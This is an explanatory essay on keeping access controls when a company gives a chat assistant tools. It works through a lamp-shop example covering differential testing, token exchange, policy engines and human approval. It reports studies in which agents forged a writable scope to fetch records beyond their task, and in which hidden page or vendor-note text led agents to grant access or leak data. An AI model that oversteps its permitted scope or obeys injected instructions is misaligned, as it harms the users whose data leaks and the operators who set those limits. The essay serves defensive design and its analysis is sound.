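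If a tool lets the model choose whose records to request, the model can get records outside its task even when the permission check works correctly. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool for a service that holds many businesses' records. The model named a business in one field, and the server correctly verified that the user was entitled to that business's data. But some users, such as managers of several hotels, are entitled to data from more than one business. In 41 trials with a plausible pretext, models asked 26 times for records outside the scope of the task, and the server supplied them every time. Removing the field made such requests impossible through a tool call, but in 12 of 56 trials the agents forged the scope, which was stored where they could write to it. The list therefore has to include settings and files that the agent can change, even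 if no tool mentions them.

For step 3, the employee who handles the requests is a more useful source than a manager. She can describe the last few requests she refused and what bothered her about them, while a manager will probably describe the written procedure.

Step 5 is the plain-script test done as a thought experiment. It takes a few minutes per action, so a team can do it before anyone builds the tool.

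### Four actions at the lamp shop

The lamp shop is about to launch two assistants. The one for customers issues refunds and changes email addresses, and the one for staff exports orders and creates accounts for new employees. All four tools call the shop's server under the identity of the person chatting, so any check the server makes still applies.

| Action | Control on the legacy path | Where the shop enforces it | Applies to the tool? |
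|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | The order belongs to the customer | Server rule | Yes |
| Refund | 30 days, and a supervisor above $200 | Server rule and staff queue | Yes |
| Refund | One request per order | Hidden button | No |
| Email change | Customer enters her password again | Page before the form | No |
| Email change | Customer enters a code sent to the new address | Server rule | Yes |
| Email change | Shop warns the old address | Settings page | No |
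| Order export | Managers only | Hidden button | No |
| Order export | One month of orders at a time | Drop-down list | No |
| Order export | Record of who exported what | Server log | Yes |
| Staff account | Owner only | Hidden page | No |
| Staff account | Sales and warehouse roles only | Drop-down list | No |
| Staff account | Owner knows whom he has hired | Owner's judgement | No |

Only four of the twelve controls apply in the assistant, although all four tools would pass a test of capability parity. The email rows show that someone who finds a customer's unlocked laptop can give the assistant his own email address and enter the code sent there, without the customer getting any warning.

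The Instagram flaw would have appeared as a row like these if the person filling in the last column had tested the address check. Meta's system was supposed to have that check, so an engineer working from memory might well have written "yes".

The shop then ranks the gaps.

| Action | Worst result | Can the shop undo it? | Remedy | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff account | An employee gives himself a manager's account | It can close the account, but not reverse what he did with it | Withdraw the tool until the server restricts it to the owner | Owner |
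| Order export | Someone leaves with every customer's address | No | Server checks for a manager's account | Lead developer |
| Email change | A thief takes over a customer's account | Usually, but he may have placed orders | Server requires a recent password entry and sends the warning | Lead developer |
| Refund | The shop pays twice for one lamp | Sometimes, if the customer agrees | Server adds up the refunds on each order | Head of customer service |

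Refunds come last, even though that gap will probably cause trouble most often. Stack Overflow similarly recommends classifying actions by how much damage they can do, so that a permission change isn't handled the same way as a routine lookup.

One row has no remedy yet because it isn't clear why the old interface limited each export to one month. The limit may have protected customers' data, or it may have kept the shop's old computer from crashing on larger exports. If the computer was the reason, the owner can drop the limit and record that he did, so that whoever compares the paths next year doesn't have to investigate it again.

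### What the established methods add

Security testers made a similar comparison long before chat assistants. *Testing for Weaker authentication in alternative channel*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guides, has testers study how the main website handles logins and password recovery, then look for every other channel that uses the same accounts. They fill in a grid of functions against channels. In the sample grid, users can change a password on the mobile site but not on the main site, and they can't log out on the mobile site. Call centres and automated phone menus count as channels too. The remedy is a consistent authentication policy that makes all the channels equally secure, which is control parity for logins.

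The lamp shop could add a chat column to that grid to find the missing password step in the email change. The new column would miss the refund and export gaps because the test covers only proof of identity.

STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft employees devised in 1999, covers more kinds of harm. It stands for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a diagram of the system and considers each threat wherever data crosses into a more trusted part. At the lamp shop, this would catch the export and the staff account. It would also raise the possibility of somebody flooding the assistant with expensive requests, which the shop's table leaves out. But a customer who asks for a second refund uses her own account and tampers with nothing, so her request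 doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories. STRIDE also examines only the new design, so the diagram won't reveal an old rule that everyone has forgotten.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* was written for language models. It traces damaging actions to three causes:

- **Excessive functionality**, such as a tool for reading email that can also send it.
- **Excessive permissions**, such as an account that can open every user's files when the task concerns one user.
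- **Excessive autonomy**, such as deleting documents with no independent approval.

This entry raises the question of whether the assistant should have a tool at all, which is easy to miss when comparing two paths. It also advises companies to have the receiving system validate every request against their security policies. This is good advice, but the lamp shop's one-request rule was never in a policy, so the shop would have to find the rule before the system could validate requests against it.

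According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's August 2026 list of LLM risks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes OWASP's separate list for agents, which includes misuse of legitimate tools and abuse of inherited credentials. A team can use the entries on both lists as headings for a discussion, but they are too general to show which of the shop's own rules has gone missing.

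**System-theoretic process analysis** (STPA) comes from safety engineering, where analysts apply it to aircraft and self-driving cars. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that STPA deals with harm that arises among components each working "as designed". For every action in a system, the analyst considers what happens if it is missing, unwanted, mistimed or cut short. For example, a refund is mistimed if the shop pays it before the customer has sent the lamp back.

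*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to agents. An analyst lists everyone the agent affects and what each person values, then turns each value into a possible loss. The analyst works out which behaviour could cause that loss and writes a requirement to prevent it. In the paper's example, an agent can list calendar events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it overlaps with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues. All three tools work properly, but the email mentions the appointment.

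Under the resulting rules, software blocks some sequences of actions, requires others, permits others without asking, and sends the rest to a person for confirmation. A list of forbidden actions would miss the required sequences. At the lamp shop, for example, one rule would require a warning to the old address after every change of email.

STPA would also reveal a problem that involves two rows of the shop's table. Suppose the developers fix the export tool so that only managers can use it, but leave the account tool for later. A sales assistant can still create a manager's account, log in with it and export the orders. An analyst using STPA starts from the loss, in this case somebody leaving with the customer list, and so will look at both tools.

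The method's results depend on the analyst. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the method's complexity and the experts' subjectivity among its limitations. Two people working separately on the same assistant would probably produce different lists, which is a reason to have two people do the analysis.

### Sending the same request both ways

A table records what people believe about a system. **Differential testing** checks those beliefs by sending the same request, as the same user, through both the old interface and the chat assistant. Somebody has to explain any difference in outcome.

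The tester makes a copy of the shop's database with a few invented customers in it. She logs in as one of them, asks for a refund on the website and saves the results. Then she restores the database, since a refund changes what the rules allow next, and makes the same request through the assistant. She compares the database records, the emails the shop sent and the log entries from the two runs, and ignores what the assistant wrote about them.

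| Legacy path | Chat path | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Allows | Allows | A match, if the amounts, notices and log entries agree |
| Refuses, or never offers it | Allows | A control is missing |
| Allows | Refuses | A capability is missing, or the assistant is too strict |
| Refuses | Refuses | A match, if software did the refusing |

For requests in the last row, the refusal in the chat may have come only from the model, so the tester should repeat each one with the plain script before she records a match.

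The most productive requests are close to a limit. She might try returning a lamp bought 30 days ago and one bought 31 days ago, refunds of $200 and $200.01, and three refunds in a row on one order. She also needs a second customer, to check whether one customer can get the other's orders. Invicti's *How to Detect BOLA API Vulnerability* explains that when a missing ownership check (broken object level authorization, or BOLA) gives one user another user's record, the request is valid and the response looks normal, so a scanner has nothing to detect. Only someone who knows which customer owns the order can tell that the response is wrong.

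Scripts should include values that no customer would type. Mellafe Zuvic attacked their own prototype action guard with 48 kinds of bad input and found that it would approve a payment of "NaN" ("not a number"), a value computers use for undefined results. The guard refused amounts greater than the ceiling, but NaN never counts as greater than another number, so the payment went through. The corrected guard requires the amount to be a real number between zero and the ceiling, and it denied all 48 kinds of input.

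Once the tests exist, the shop should run them every night, because a new model or an edit to the tool can let the assistant bypass a control long after launch.

If staff handled these requests before, there may be no old system to test alongside the assistant. The shop can instead collect cases that its staff refused last year and give them to the assistant. It should also include approved cases, because an assistant that refuses everyone would get a perfect score on the refused cases alone.

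### Watching for a repeated action

The shop will miss some gaps despite all of this, so it also needs to detect when someone is using one. An attacker who finds a way to change a stranger's email address will probably do it again.

The simplest monitor is a daily count. If an average of five customers a day change their email address, independently of one another, the chance of 15 or more changes on one day is about 1 in 4,400, so an alert set at 15 would go off by chance about once in twelve years. In practice it will go off more often, for instance when an email provider closes down, but someone can check the cause in a few minutes.

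Counts are less useful for a large company. The Instagram attackers repeated one action for unrelated accounts, but an account-recovery tool normally handles such requests all day. Meta's figures come to about 460 affected users a day, which may not stand out on a service of that size.

Meta would have done better to count reset links sent to addresses that aren't on the account. There should never be any, so a single one is enough for an alert. The program that counts them should be separate from the recovery code and read the records directly, because otherwise the same mistake could disable both. The lamp shop can also watch for events that should never happen, such as an email change with no recent password entry or a staff account that the owner didn't request.

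The shop can also compare the two paths after launch. If the web form grants 70% of refund requests and the assistant grants 95%, the assistant may be attracting a larger share of honest customers, or it may not be enforcing a rule that the form enforces. The shop can't tell which from the percentages alone, but the gap is a reason to check how the assistant applies the refund rules.

An investigator needs a record that identifies the person behind each action and that the agent can't edit. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that software should store authorization outside the prompt instead of inferring it later from the transcript. It describes AEGIS, a system that holds high-risk calls for human approval and writes each decision to a signed log. Every entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so if anyone alters an old entry, the fingerprint in the next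 one no longer matches.

OWASP warns that logging and rate limits don't prevent excessive agency and only reduce the damage. The reduction is easy to estimate:

**greatest number of accounts lost = changes allowed per hour × hours until someone stops the attack**

If the assistant can change at most 10 addresses an hour and somebody reads the alerts within 12 hours, an attacker can take over at most 120 accounts. With no limit, the attacker could take over thousands overnight.

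### Undocumented rules, tool combinations and old mistakes

Many companies can't list their old rules because nobody wrote them down and the people who knew them have left. Differential testing helps because the old system's responses serve as the expected results. The shop can see that the website refuses a request without knowing why. It can also replay old requests from the server's logs, including the ones the server rejected.

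The log reveals only some of the missing controls. Hidden buttons and browser checks leave no refusals there because they stop a request before it reaches the server. Staff who hung up on suspicious callers may have left no record either. The inventory will be incomplete at any company with a long history, so it is sensible to launch with fewer tools, since an assistant that can only look up orders needs a much shorter table.

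The number of tool combinations is a harder problem because there are too many for any team to review by hand. The airline agent in τ²-bench has 12 tools, which can form 12⁵ = 248,832 different sequences of five calls, not counting the choice of customer or amount.

A team can often avoid having to anticipate every sequence of actions by checking the condition at the point where the harm would occur. For example, a server that adds up the refunds on each order stops every sequence that would overpay, including those nobody thought of. Leaks of information are much harder to stop this way, because a secret can leak through any tool that writes text.

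Software can search some of the combinations. Doshi and colleagues described their calendar agent in Alloy, a language for modelling systems, whose analyser examines every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found a sequence that leaked private data when the model had no rules. Once they added rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants. They call the results preliminary. Alloy checked a small model of the tools, not the running software, and the rules depend on labels such as "private" that most tools don't yet supply.

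Parity also preserves old mistakes. If an assistant had copied the help desk in Clorox's complaint, a differential test would have shown a perfect match. The legacy path is a useful reference because it has handled real customers and thieves for years, but it can still be wrong. STRIDE and the excessive-agency entry help more with faults that both paths share, since neither uses the old system as its standard.

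Requiring parity between the paths could also preserve controls that only waste people's time. L'Oréal's advisers, for example, would not want 15 screens restored. But the comparison only identifies differences. Someone at the company must then decide deliberately whether to keep the new behaviour, and may conclude that it is better.

### Evidence that these methods find gaps

The best evidence for listing every route comes from ordinary web applications. *ABSENTIA* (2026) describes software that directs AI agents to map each route in an application to the code behind it, then look for missing permission checks. In a test, the software found 19 access-control flaws, while an agent using the same model without the map found 3. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used programs that search code for risky patterns, found none, because no general pattern can specify rules such as who should own an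 invoice.

The map is the most likely reason for this large difference. However, a language model that reviewed the reported flaws confirmed only 51% of them, so a developer would spend a lot of time on false alarms. The test also covered server code, so it would not have found an unwritten rule that only a supervisor knew.

Web-security researchers have also found previously unknown flaws by building tools that compare what a form rejects with what its server accepts. This is differential testing, and an assistant that skips the form reaches the server much as these tools do. In *A2CT*, however, Schlaubitz, Veyisoglu and Rennhard describe access-control flaws as much harder to detect automatically than the common kinds of flaws.

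The evidence for the checklists is thinner. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP checked its latest ranking against 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. A vote by practitioners still made up three-quarters of the score, and the incident data supported excessive agency's rise in the ranking. That is a reason to worry about excessive agency, but it doesn't show that teams who read the entry find more gaps than teams who don't.

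Researchers have found flaws by following a function along a second route, as AppOmni did at ServiceNow. But they publish their successes, and nobody counts the products where the same method found nothing. No one seems to have published a trial of a two-path table on a chat assistant before launch.

A company can run its own small trial to see how well its team finds missing checks. One developer removes ten checks from a test copy of the system and keeps the list secret while the rest of the team looks for what is missing. If they find only eight, they have probably missed some of the real gaps too, and the two they missed suggest where to look.

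## Should the agent inherit the old rules or restate them?

Once a company lists the controls its assistant would skip, it has to choose a remedy for each. For a rule like the lamp shop's $200 refund limit, the developers have four options.

1. **Inherit the rule.** The refund tool sends its request to the server check that the website already uses, with a delegated credential that identifies the customer.
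2. **Restate it in the prompt.** The developers write the limit into the system prompt, and the model decides whether to follow it.
3. **Restate it in a guard.** They write the limit again in an action guard or a **policy engine**, a program that stores rules and decides whether each request may go ahead.
4. **Move it, then inherit it.** If the rule exists only on a screen, they first move it to the server, where the website and the assistant both have to pass it.

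Restating creates a second copy of any rule the server already enforces. Inheriting and moving leave only one.

### How the customer's identity reaches the old check

An ownership check on the server works only if the request identifies the customer. Companies commonly use OAuth for this, a standard that lets a customer give a program limited access to her account without sharing her password. When she logs in, an authorization server issues a **token**, a signed digital pass that identifies her and lists what its holder may do.

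The assistant could forward her token to the order system. The Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids this and requires each tool server to accept only tokens issued for its own use. This prevents a thief from stealing a token from one service and using it at another.

**Token exchange** trades the customer's token for a new one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define the procedure, which would handle the lamp refund like this:

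1. The assistant's service sends the authorization server two tokens, the customer's (the subject token) and its own (the actor token). It names the order system as the destination and asks for permission to request refunds.
2. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for this customer. The customer's token can include a field that names who may act for her.
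3. It issues a new token that names the customer as the subject, the assistant as the actor and the order system as the only place to use it. The token can expire quickly. In the standard's own example, it lasts one minute.
4. The order system applies its ownership, date and amount rules to the customer named in the token, and can log both names.

Nothing the customer types can change these fields, because the authorization server signs the token.

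Jones and colleagues call it **delegation** when the new token names both the customer and the assistant, and **impersonation** when it names only the customer, so that the order system can't tell the two apart. The ownership check works equally well in both cases, but only delegation lets the shop log her actions separately from the assistant's or apply a stricter limit to the assistant. If the service sends no actor token, impersonation is the only option.

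AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an employee asking a chat agent for sales records. AWS's software exchanges her token for a Salesforce token, and Salesforce returns only the records she may see under its existing sharing rules. AWS calls the agent "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper". But the example's settings include "Actor token: None", which makes the exchange impersonation by the standard's definition. Salesforce may be able to identify the agent another way, such as by the application that requested the exchange, but a company should check this before relying on the logs.

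A delegated token also leaves a lot unrestricted. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission such as "read files" doesn't specify why or how often the agent may read them, or to whom it may send the contents. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on passing authority between agents, adds that token exchange can't restrict combinations of permitted actions or take account of what the agent has already done, and proposes infrastructure that would do both.

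### How a policy engine evaluates a refund

In March 2026 AWS made a policy engine for agents generally available (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The engine works at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and checks every tool call that goes through the gateway before allowing it.

AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a single refund of $450. The gateway takes the user's identity from her token, and takes the tool's name and inputs from the model's call. It combines them into a request with four parts:

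- the principal, who is the user
- the action, which is the refund tool
- the resource, which is the gateway
- the context, which is the order number and the amount

The engine then compares the request with rules written in Cedar, AWS's policy language. One rule permits this user to refund amounts under $500, so the call goes ahead. If any "forbid" rule had matched, the engine would have denied the call, even with a matching "permit" rule. In line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it also denies any call that matches no rule, so a tool stays blocked until someone writes a rule that permits it.

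The customer can't get the engine to waive a rule, but she may be able to influence the facts it uses. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can refer to the tool's inputs, details in the user's token and very little else, so it can't look up an order. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a sample rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the model supplies that date as a tool input. If a customer convinces the model that she ordered last week, the engine will apply the rule to the wrong date. The lamp shop's server avoids this problem by reading the date from the order itself.

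Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests, so three refunds of $190 would each pass a $200 limit. AWS left out loops and stored state so that the engine runs fast and other software can analyse the rules mathematically. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes another Cedar setup that supplies the number of calls so far and the hour of the day, which would let a company limit an agent's pace. To catch a refund split into smaller ones, someone would still have to supply the total already refunded on the order.

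### The case for inheriting

The argument for inheriting has three premises.

1. The rule exists in code, at a point that the website and the assistant's tool can both reach.
2. The customer's verified identity reaches that point.
3. The rule does not depend on how fast people work or on anyone's judgement.

If all three hold, the server treats a request from the assistant exactly as it treats one from the website, whichever model the shop buys. When the shop changes a limit, the change applies to both at once. For an old system, the biggest advantage of inheriting is probably that it preserves server rules that everyone at the company has forgotten, whereas a developer can restate only the rules she knows about.

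The first premise is often false. Only four of the twelve controls in the lamp shop's comparison applied to its assistants, even though every tool called the server under the right identity. AWS's own example has a similar gap. Its document search service can't enforce a separate limit for each employee, so the agent's code adds a filter for that employee's department, which AWS warns against in the rest of the article. AWS suggests separate document collections for companies that need stricter isolation.

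Moving the missing rule to the server can break things that used to work. Suppose the lamp shop moves its one-request rule from the web page into the refund function. An employee who used that function to refund a second broken lamp on the same order will no longer be able to. The developers have to find every program that calls the function and decide which ones need an exception. This work is usually worth doing when money or accounts are at stake, and Meta promised this kind of repair when it said it would fix the address check before relaunching its recovery tool. But a company with a twenty-year-old system and a small team may reasonably put the rule in a guard first.

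AppOmni demonstrated that a flaw in ServiceNow let a stranger inherit an administrator's rights. This is the best objection to the second premise, but it isn't a reason to prefer restating the rules over inheriting them, because a policy engine would have read the same false identity.

Even a correct identity doesn't prove that the customer asked for the action. A delegated credential limits the assistant to the actions she has a right to request (U in the earlier gap formula), but hidden text can still trigger one of those without her asking.

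As for the third premise, some server rules were adequate only because people are slow, such as the rule that lets the lamp shop's employees open any customer's record. A daily limit on the server fixes that, and developers can set a lower limit for the assistant if a token identifies it as the actor. They can't encode a supervisor's judgement in the same way.

### The case for restating

Some of the old rules were never code, so the agent can't inherit them and someone has to write them down. If the shop wants a supervisor to look at repeated breakage claims, it presumably wants that for claims made on the website too, so the shared server is a better place for the new rule than the agent.

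The argument that agents combine tools is stronger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user is allowed to open the invoices and email the auditor, so every inherited check passes. The restriction to totals applied only to this task, so no older system contains it.

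Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files each new file came from and compares that record with the user's instructions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in prepared scenarios. When they let it block actions, one agent did something harmful in 5.0% of cases, down from 43.3%. A monitor like this restates a rule outside the model, but unlike Cedar it keeps a history.

An agent may also need narrower rights than its user. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that if a user with a $500 payment limit tells an agent to pay $100, the limit doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499. An inherited rule would allow that payment, because the user could have made it herself. A narrower credential is part of the answer. Stack Overflow recommends that a token for summarizing a customer's support tickets should be useless for refunding her last order. This restricts which tools the agent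 can use but not the amount it can pay, which someone or something has to extract from the user's request. Surapani and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to turn a request in ordinary language into an enforceable permission.

AWS also argues that a policy engine makes rules easier to audit. Checks inside each tool are harder to bypass by persuading the model than instructions in a prompt are, but a company with dozens of tools will struggle to find and review them all. A policy engine keeps them in one list that a non-programmer can read. AWS sells the engine, but its argument has some merit, since a rule such as a refund limit can be hard to find in old code.

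### Two copies of one rule

The main drawback of restating the rules is **rule drift**, in which two copies of a rule diverge because somebody changed only one. Rules can change much more often than the software around them. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) studied a system at Norway's cancer registry that checks incoming medical reports. The system's source code had hardly changed since its introduction, but staff had changed its rules on 28 occasions.

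Suppose a company keeps a second copy of rules like these for its assistant and remembers to update it 95% of the time. If the rules change 28 times, the chance that it makes every update is 0.95²⁸, or about 24%. Companies have trouble with this even without agents. *Towards Inconsistency Measurement in Business Rule Bases* (2019) notes that their rule collections contain both duplicates and contradictions.

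The copy can also be wrong from the start. AWS created the Cedar policy language, but its *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less" and then gives a sample rule that permits only amounts below $500. The engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is easy to make, and in a shop it would annoy a few customers.

Software can help with the copying. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates written policies into Cedar and a second step checks the result. Its rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules. However, the system can translate only what somebody wrote. *PolicyBank* (2026) uses the term "policy gap" for the difference between the rules an agent receives and what the organization meant, and translating incomplete rules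 more accurately does not close that gap.

AWS offers a tool that compares two versions of a Cedar policy and reports which one allows more. In AWS's example, a developer adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule. The edit looks stricter, but a customer can now get a bulk discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old version would have excluded. People often miss mistakes like this. The tool only compares Cedar policies, so it won't detect a change to the server's refund limit. To catch that, the company could use the engine's log-only mode, which records decisions without enforcing them, and investigate whenever those decisions differ from the server's.

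Drift is much less dangerous if the guard stands in front of the server rule instead of replacing it. A request then has to pass both checks, so an outdated guard can't allow anything the server forbids. Suppose both copies allow refunds for 30 days, and the shop then shortens the limit on the server to 14. If a customer asks on day 20, the guard lets the request through, but the server refuses it. If the guard had replaced the server rule, the shop would have paid. Now suppose the shop lengthens the server's limit to 60 days instead and forgets to update the guard. A customer who asks on day 45 is wrongly refused, but she will probably complain, and a developer can fix the guard.

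*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) includes a tool for handling drift. When an app changes, its developers give the tool a list of the changes, and it suggests updates to the agent's rules. This still depends on the developers remembering to provide the list.

### Telling a model a rule

A rule in the system prompt drifts in the same way, and the model may not follow even the current version. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested agents that browse the web for a user, using pages whose text steered them towards granting access the user never mentioned. With no defence, the agents granted it in all 73 attack runs of the main test. When the researchers told one agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, that only the user's task could authorize such a grant, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. Haiku is a small model and ten runs are few, but a company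 would not accept a server check with a failure rate close to that. The paper recommends comparing the request with the user's task at the point where the action completes.

Ordinary code can be too strict. The guards that Kang and colleagues tested on airline rules also blocked many changes that customers were entitled to. That is a reason to write in code only the rules that code can check from reliable records, but these errors don't make a rule in a prompt any more binding.

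The prompt is still a good place to explain rules that software enforces elsewhere. Without the 30-day limit in its prompt, the lamp shop's assistant may promise refunds that the server then refuses, and the shop could end up before a tribunal as Air Canada did. The developers can reduce drift between the prompt and the server by having the refund tool return the current limit and the reason for a refusal, so the model repeats the server's rule instead of an outdated one from its prompt.

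### Four rules compared

The choice depends heavily on the rule. Suppose the lamp shop wants to keep these four on the chat path.

| Rule | Inherit under the customer's identity | Restate in the prompt | Restate in a policy engine without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $200 in total on one order need a supervisor | Works if the server adds up the refunds | A customer may persuade the model | Checks each amount but not the total |
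| A contractor may view a price list but not copy it | Works only if the file service treats reading by an agent as copying | The model already has the text | Works only if the token or tool call identifies the file as view-only |
| No password reset for 48 hours after a change of email address | Works if the server records the time of the change | The model may accept a story about an emergency | Works only if the token includes the time of the change |
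| A supervisor senses that something is wrong | Works only if the request still reaches him | The model may notice some cases | Catches only patterns that someone has described |

The refund cap is the easiest rule to handle. The shop should put the total on the server and have the assistant inherit the cap. If the owner is nervous about the new assistant, she can add a guard that stops it from paying more than $50 without help. That rule applies only to the assistant, so it doesn't duplicate an existing one, and she can raise the limit when she trusts the assistant more.

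With the view-only file, inheriting the old rules can cause the failure, because the assistant receives the contractor's right to read the file but not the limits his screen placed on copying it. The file service has to refuse to give text to any program acting for someone who lacks the right to copy, as Microsoft's encryption does with its EXTRACT right. If the shop can't change its file service, it should keep those files away from the assistant.

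Whether the assistant inherits the 48-hour delay depends on what caused it. If the server stores the time of each address change and refuses password resets until two days have passed, the assistant inherits the delay. If the delay existed only because an employee processed address changes every other morning, the assistant will make the change at once. The developers then need to write the delay into the shared server, because otherwise a thief could change the address in the chat and reset the password on the website. They also need to send a warning to the old address, since the owner can't use the delay to object to a change she hasn't heard about.

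No option fully captures the supervisor's sense that something is wrong. Some of what he notices can become a rule, such as sending a customer's third breakage claim in a year to the staff queue. For the rest, the shop has to keep sending him requests. A model can help by flagging odd ones, as long as it can add requests to his queue but not remove them. Then, even if someone persuades the model, it can't approve a request that the server would have sent to the supervisor.

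### A person who approves

Many companies plan to cover the remaining gaps by having a person approve what the agent does. They first need to decide whose approval to require. A confirmation button for the customer doesn't protect the lamp shop, because a customer who wants a second refund will press it. Only an employee can approve on the shop's behalf, preferably not the one who asked for the refund.

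People also approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of them. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

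An automated check that uses a model to classify each command blocked 89% of the same commands. Based on the published counts, human testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so adding a tester after the check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and the testers had less to lose than a supervisor spending his employer's money because they were not working on their own code. But others have found a similar pattern. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports, and in 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking.

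What the approver sees makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four screens and had each volunteer judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

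| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further improvement from the full log to the combined effect may be due to chance. After adjustment, it was an estimated 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

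Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and conditions were favourable because half of the requests they saw were unsafe. A supervisor who sees one bad refund in a hundred will get used to pressing "approve", and the experience of Anthropic's testers suggests this can happen quickly.

Reviewing 200 refunds a day at 33 seconds each would also take a supervisor about 110 minutes. The lamp shop's old queue avoided this by sending him only refunds above $200, and the new one should be about as selective. Otherwise, a supervisor who used to think about a few large refunds could end up clicking through every small one without much thought.

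Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected some plans for being clumsy rather than dangerous, but they were evidently reading them. The software then has to ensure that the agent does only what the person approved. Hossain and colleagues' design ties each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checks again if any of them changes.

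### When each option is right

The arguments support a fairly definite order of preference for each rule.

- **Inherit** when the server already enforces the rule, the login is sound, and the rule still works if requests arrive at machine speed.
- **Move the rule to the shared service** when it should apply to everyone but only a screen or an employee's habit enforces it. Rules about money, accounts and elapsed time usually belong here.
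- **Use a guard or policy engine** when the rule applies only to agents, when it depends on the task the user set, or when nobody can change the old system soon enough. Keep whatever server rules exist behind it, and use a guard with memory if the rule depends on earlier actions.
- **Rely on the prompt alone** only when a mistake would be cheap and easy to undo.
- **Ask a person** when the decision needs facts or judgement that the software lacks, the cases are rare, and the approver doesn't benefit from saying yes.

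Practitioners still disagree about where to put the central rules. In one article, AWS recommends leaving access decisions to the services behind the agent. In another, it recommends putting authorization in a layer outside both the agent and its tools. The two approaches are compatible if the services control what the user may do and that layer controls what the agent may do for her, but a team that reads just one article could easily build only half of the protection.

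The standards for agents' credentials are also unsettled. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) observes that existing systems represent the acting agent inconsistently and proposes a common format. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that no production-ready standard for agents' identity and delegation has emerged. A shop that controls its own login and order systems can use token exchange today. But if its assistant passes work to another company's agent, that company's systems may receive the customer's identity without the identity of the agent acting for her.

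Sources disagree more sharply about human approval. Stack Overflow wants either a person or a hard policy rule to control payments, deletions and account recovery. Anthropic's coding agent uses an automated check by default for most users, based on evidence that people do worse, though Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the lamp shop, a hard rule is better wherever it can write one. The supervisor should review requests involving chandeliers, with the customer's order history on the same screen.
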